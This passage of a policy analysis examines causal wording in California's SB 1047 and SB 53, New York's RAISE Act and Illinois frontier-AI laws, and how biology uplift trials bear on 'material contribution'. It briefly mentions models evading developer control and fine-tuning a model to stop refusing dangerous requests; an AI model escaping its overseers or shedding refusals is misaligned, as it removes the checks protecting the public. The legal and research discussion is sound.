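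| What the group did | Spring test | But-for test, applied to Acme's release | Substantial-factor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Acme's model when no other covered model existed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Used both models, either of which would have been enough | Yes | No | Yes |
| Used only Acme's model, though Zenith's would have worked as well | Yes | No | Uncertain |

If the group uses both models, neither company is responsible for the attack under the but-for test. California's jury instructions avoid this result when two fires merge, because judges then omit the optional but-for sentence. The case is harder if the group uses only Acme's model. Acme could ask the judge to keep the sentence, because Zenith's unused model is like a second fire that nobody lit. The argument for omitting it is that only Acme's model helped the group.

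The but-for test would also have given developers an incentive to wait for a rival to release a dangerous model, then argue that their own added no risk. Before Zenith releases its model, Acme's release makes the attack possible. Afterwards, each company can argue that the attack would have been possible without its own model. Open-model advocates make a similar argument about marginal risk. It is sound for each release considered alone, but it would leave no developer responsible for the combined effect.

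The text gives a court good reasons not to apply the but-for test so strictly. The exclusion for developers removes a harm only if the developer's act neither caused nor materially enabled it, and "materially enabled" would be redundant if it required but-for causation. The exclusion for public information is also evidence of legislators' intent, since it does not count other covered models as alternative sources. It would be odd if Acme could excuse its whole release by pointing to Zenith's model but could not excuse an answer that way. The sponsors claimed only that judges would *often* look for a but-for cause.

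All of this would help only if someone could tell which model the attackers had used, so the California Legislature required developers to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that others could trace a model's actions and the resulting critical harms back to it. That would be easier for a company that runs its own model and keeps records than for one that publishes a model for anyone to download.

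### Lawyers, critics and the veto

Law firms mostly described the new wording without interpreting it, but a description could still change its meaning. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, summarized critical harms as mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused or materially enabled by a covered model that "creates or uses" weapons of mass destruction, or that conducts or instructs cyberattacks. The bill also covers cases where a person creates or uses the weapon and the model materially enables that. Read literally, the summary would leave out a model that teaches a terrorist to make or use such a weapon, which is the case the sponsors worried about most.

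Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) described the bill's purpose, in the words of its legislative findings, as curbing AI's potential to create "novel threats". A developer could have argued in court that this purpose excluded harms people could already cause as easily without the model. That would support a counterfactual reading of "materially enabled", although the bill also listed old dangers such as nuclear weapons.

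SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* (2024) reported that critics still considered the bill too vague. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments added flexibility and clarity but found substantial problems with the bill's "underlying construct". An earlier letter from members of Congress had objected that the bill addressed hypothetical mass casualties but not demonstrable harms such as deepfakes, an objection that no change to the causal wording could have met.

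The complaint about vagueness applies more strongly to "materially enabled" than to most of the bill. Mowshowitz could answer objections to "reasonable care" because it is the default standard in common law and courts have applied it for generations. "Materially enabled" has no comparable history in California negligence law, where the usual term is "substantial factor". If legislators wanted the ordinary tort standard, as Calvin said they did, they could have written "substantial factor".

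Developers of open models worried mainly about what other people would do to their models after release. Mowshowitz understood the final bill to leave the original developer responsible for any fine-tuned version that cost less than $10 million to make. That was probably the intention, but the definition of a derivative was badly drafted. It covered a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Under the literal wording, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless someone also combines it with other software. Inside Global Tech reported the $10 million minimum but wrongly said the fine-tuning had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

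If a court had read the definition literally, the causal wording would have mattered much more. The state could not have relied on the altered copy counting as a derivative, so it would have had to show that the original model materially enabled what the copy did. That would have been fairly easy if someone had only trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, because the original already contained the dangerous knowledge. It would have been much harder if they had taught it virology from new data.

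Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so no court had to decide any of this. Foley & Lardner, in *California Dreamin'* (2024), reported that he objected to which models the bill covered, and causation does not seem to have been among his reasons.

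## Later state laws and studies of counterfactual uplift

Wiener introduced a narrower bill the next year, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It followed the recommendations of a working group on frontier models that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of its wording. The test in all three laws is now whether a developer's conduct will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, though New York's legislature first passed a bill with SB 1047's phrase, "caused or materially enabled".

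### California's "materially contribute"

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident that involves the model doing one of these things:

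- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

"Contribute" is a weaker verb than "enable". A person can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway, so the new wording is harder to read as a but-for test and is closer to California's substantial-factor test. If criminals use both Acme's and Zenith's models, and either would have been enough to cause the harm, each company has contributed. People can still argue about how much help "materially" requires.

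For weapons, the law also sets an "expert-level" standard, which concerns the quality of the help regardless of what the attacker could have done without it. A virologist who gets a plan she could have written herself has received expert-level assistance, and only the words "materially contribute" might exclude her case. More troublingly, elementary advice could be decisive for a beginner who is stuck on one step, even though it isn't expert-level.

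An earlier draft was broader in most respects. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes a separate term, "dangerous capability", which included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By the committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), in September, legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opposition. They folded the term into "catastrophic risk", much as the same committee had removed "hazardous capability" in June 2024, and the definition no longer covered help for human hackers. They did widen the definition in one way, by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. Under the final law, the cyberattack clause does not cover a model that writes attack code for a person who supervises the attack, however much the model helps. SB 1047 would have counted that help if the model gave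 precise instructions.

The September text added an exclusion for public information, again to meet opposition. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model". The requirement of similar form works well when a model assembles a plan from obscure papers, because nobody has published the plan itself and so the exclusion doesn't apply. But the text no longer includes SB 1047's reference to an "ordinary person", so the exclusion seems to apply if a single obscure paper contains the whole plan, even though few amateurs would have found it.

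SB 53's definition of a foundation model has no size threshold, so small open models, which would have counted as public sources under SB 1047, don't count under SB 53. The exclusion for publicly available information therefore won't grow as small models improve, which makes the reference to foundation models more important over time. It is still unclear whether a forum post that repeats a model's answer counts as a public source.

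SB 53 also fixed the exclusion for combined software. It excludes harm from a frontier model working with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", and it drops SB 1047's clumsy reference to the other software's ability to do harm. The new wording is sensible but adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

Summaries of the law often omit its causal wording. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) refers to a developer's use of a model that "could cause" the deaths or damage, which sounds like a stricter link than the statute requires. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists contributing to mass casualties and giving expert-level weapons assistance as if either were enough. The statute requires a contribution to mass harm in every case, through weapons assistance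 or one of the other two routes.

### New York's two versions

Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) described New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as inspired by SB 1047. The bill borrowed the phrases "critical harm" and "caused or materially enabled". It also added a rule, absent from SB 1047, for harm that a human inflicts with a model's help.

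Legislators rewrote that rule within a week. Plural (2025), a legislative tracker, dates one version of the Senate bill to 3 June 2025 and the next to 9 June, and both houses passed the bill on 12 June. Under the 3 June version, published by the New York State Senate, a developer was not responsible for a human's act unless its own activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". This was an uplift test much like California's in the spring of 2024, except that the baseline excluded only that one developer's activities. The words "more likely" would also have covered cases where someone could have made a weapon unaided but would not otherwise have tried.

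The version that passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), used a test from tort law instead. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, the human's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable "probable consequence" of those activities, and it had to be reasonably possible to prevent or reduce the harm through better design, security or safety protocols. This is the ordinary standard that SB 1047's sponsors had said they wanted but never named in the bill's text.

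The Future of Privacy Forum considered the "probable consequence" condition narrower than SB 53's standard. That is right if "probable" means more likely than not, because hardly any developer could expect a release to lead to a mass killing. But a court might have read it as ordinary foreseeability. Either way, the conditions were awkward to apply. The same definition governed a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer would have had to judge, before release, how foreseeable an unknown future attacker's conduct was.

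According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace all of this text with California's law or veto it, then negotiated a compromise with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. She signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates her signature on the amended version to 27 March 2026. The original was due to take effect ninety days after it became law, about a week before she signed the amended version, so "caused or materially enabled" may briefly have been in force in New York.

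The replacement, published by the New York State Senate (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeals the earlier article and copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the exclusions. It drops the rule about human actors but keeps a sentence preserving a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. That sentence gives courts no guidance on whether the argument should succeed. Summaries of New York's standard may be out of date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), written at the time of the first signing, still gives the standard as "critical harm" with a threshold of 100 deaths.

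### Illinois, and a bill that turned the phrase around

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same causal words and exclusions as those two definitions.

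Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, also uses "materially enabled", but to limit developers' liability. It would shield them from liability for harms "caused or materially enabled by a frontier model" if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A broad reading of the phrase would therefore protect developers from more claims, whereas in SB 1047 it would have exposed them to more. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill, that Anthropic supported a different one, and that experts thought SB 3444 unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists a February referral on AI and social media as the bill's last action.

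### What depends on the words

None of the laws now on the books has SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models or its penalties tied to actual harm.

| Text | Causal words | Ban on releasing a dangerous model | What the state can penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Caused or materially enabled | Yes | Mainly violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Caused or materially enabled, with a substantial-factor rule for human actors | Yes | Any breach of the developer's duties |
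| SB 53 | Materially contribute | No | Failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the developer's own framework |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Materially contribute | No | The same failures |
| Illinois SB 315 | Materially contribute | No | The same failures, and failure to obtain an audit |

The definition's wording now mainly determines which risks a developer must assess and disclose. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, summarize its assessments when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries about models it uses internally. If a risk falls outside the definition, the developer can leave it out of all three.

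The words affect only some incident reports. Developers must report harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the whole definition applies, including its requirement that the risk was foreseeable. But they must also report any death or injury that results from stolen model weights or from losing control of a model, even if only one person is injured. California allows 15 days for a report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three allow only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

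Penalties reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in the other two states. If terrorists used a model to kill a thousand people, the state couldn't fine the developer for the deaths, even if the model's contribution was enormous. It would have to show a violation such as a false statement or a departure from the published framework, but not that the violation led to the attack. Victims could still sue for negligence, since all three laws preserve other remedies. A California jury would ordinarily be asked whether the developer's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm.

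Courts have few occasions to say what "materially contribute" means. The New York and Illinois versions don't take effect until January 2027. California's law has been in force since January 2026, but only the Attorney General can bring a penalty case, and most such cases would concern documents. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several definitions each year, but "catastrophic risk" is not among them. New York's new oversight office has general rulemaking power and could define the phrase. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, so auditors may have to interpret it. For now, developers largely interpret the phrase themselves and choose their own thresholds.

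### What controlled trials have measured

A developer deciding whether its model would contribute materially to a biological attack needs evidence of what the model adds. Two studies from February 2026 provide some, but they support different conclusions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model a procedure used in virus research. One group had the internet, and the other also had the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

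In the group with models, 5.2 percent finished the whole procedure, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a moderate reduction in success and more than a doubling. So few people finished the procedure that two more in the model group would have put it ahead, which makes the result only weak evidence that the models made no difference.

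*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested how much models help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience, but no expertise in biology, did longer tasks, typically one each. The sample was small, but across eight sets of tasks, participants with models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 6.9.

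The two results are compatible, because a person who gets a correct answer from a model still has to carry out the work in the laboratory. The computer study is more relevant to "expert-level assistance" because it measures the quality of answers. The laboratory trial is closer to testing a material contribution to actual deaths, though it is still far from an attack. Its participants were volunteers with a fixed schedule, and newer models were available by the time the results came out.

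### From an average to one attack

An uplift trial compares groups, and a developer assessing a risk in advance can use that comparison directly because the developer is also asking about many possible users. A court dealing with a single attack has to decide what the model contributed to that attack.

As a hypothetical example of the 1.4 estimate, if 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed with only the internet, 70 of 1,000 similar attempts succeed with a model. At least 20 of those 70 successes, or 29 percent, needed the model. The trial doesn't show whether a particular attacker is one of the 20 or one of the 50 who would have succeeded anyway. Civil plaintiffs generally have to show that their account is more likely than not, so if the average were their only evidence of but-for causation, the model would have to at least double the success rate. The trial's interval runs from below 1 to above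 2, so it doesn't establish whether the model meets that threshold.

The figure is a minimum because the average subtracts the people the model misled from the people it helped. If 20 attempts succeed only because of the model and 20 others fail only because of it, the trial shows no uplift, even though the model was a but-for cause of 20 attacks. A developer therefore can't defend against a lawsuit simply by citing a trial that showed no average effect.

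A court would also have evidence that an uplift study lacks. Records of the attacker's conversations might show that he failed at one step for months, asked the model about it and succeeded the next day. That would be good evidence of causation, whatever average effect the study found. Under the words "materially contribute", the model may also have contributed in the other 50 cases, because a model can play a real part in an attack that would have succeeded without it.

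### The moving baseline

Participants in the laboratory trial could switch freely among three companies' models. The trial therefore measured what frontier models add as a group, the same comparison the spring version of SB 1047 used. It can't show how much any one company's model added, because that would require a control group with access to every other company's models.

The choice of baseline can matter more than anything about the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed with only the internet, 200 with the internet and existing models, and 220 with a new model as well.

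| What the control group has | Successes without the new model | Successes with it | Ratio | Minimum share of successes that needed what the control group lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 50 | 220 | 4.4 | 77 percent |
| Internet and existing models | 200 | 220 | 1.1 | 9 percent |

The first row shows the effect of AI in general, and the second shows the effect of one more release, which is the marginal risk that advocates of open models want people to measure. As models spread, the second comparison better describes a real attacker's options, but its ratio tends towards 1 for each new model even as the total danger grows. It also becomes harder to give a control group the internet without AI as search engines use AI to answer questions.

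The three laws set a baseline only for public information, where no foundation model counts as an alternative source. They set none for the main question of whether a release will materially contribute to a catastrophe. A developer could report the 1.1 and call the contribution immaterial, while a regulator could cite the 4.4 for the same model. None of the laws expressly requires the published summary to state which comparison produced the number.
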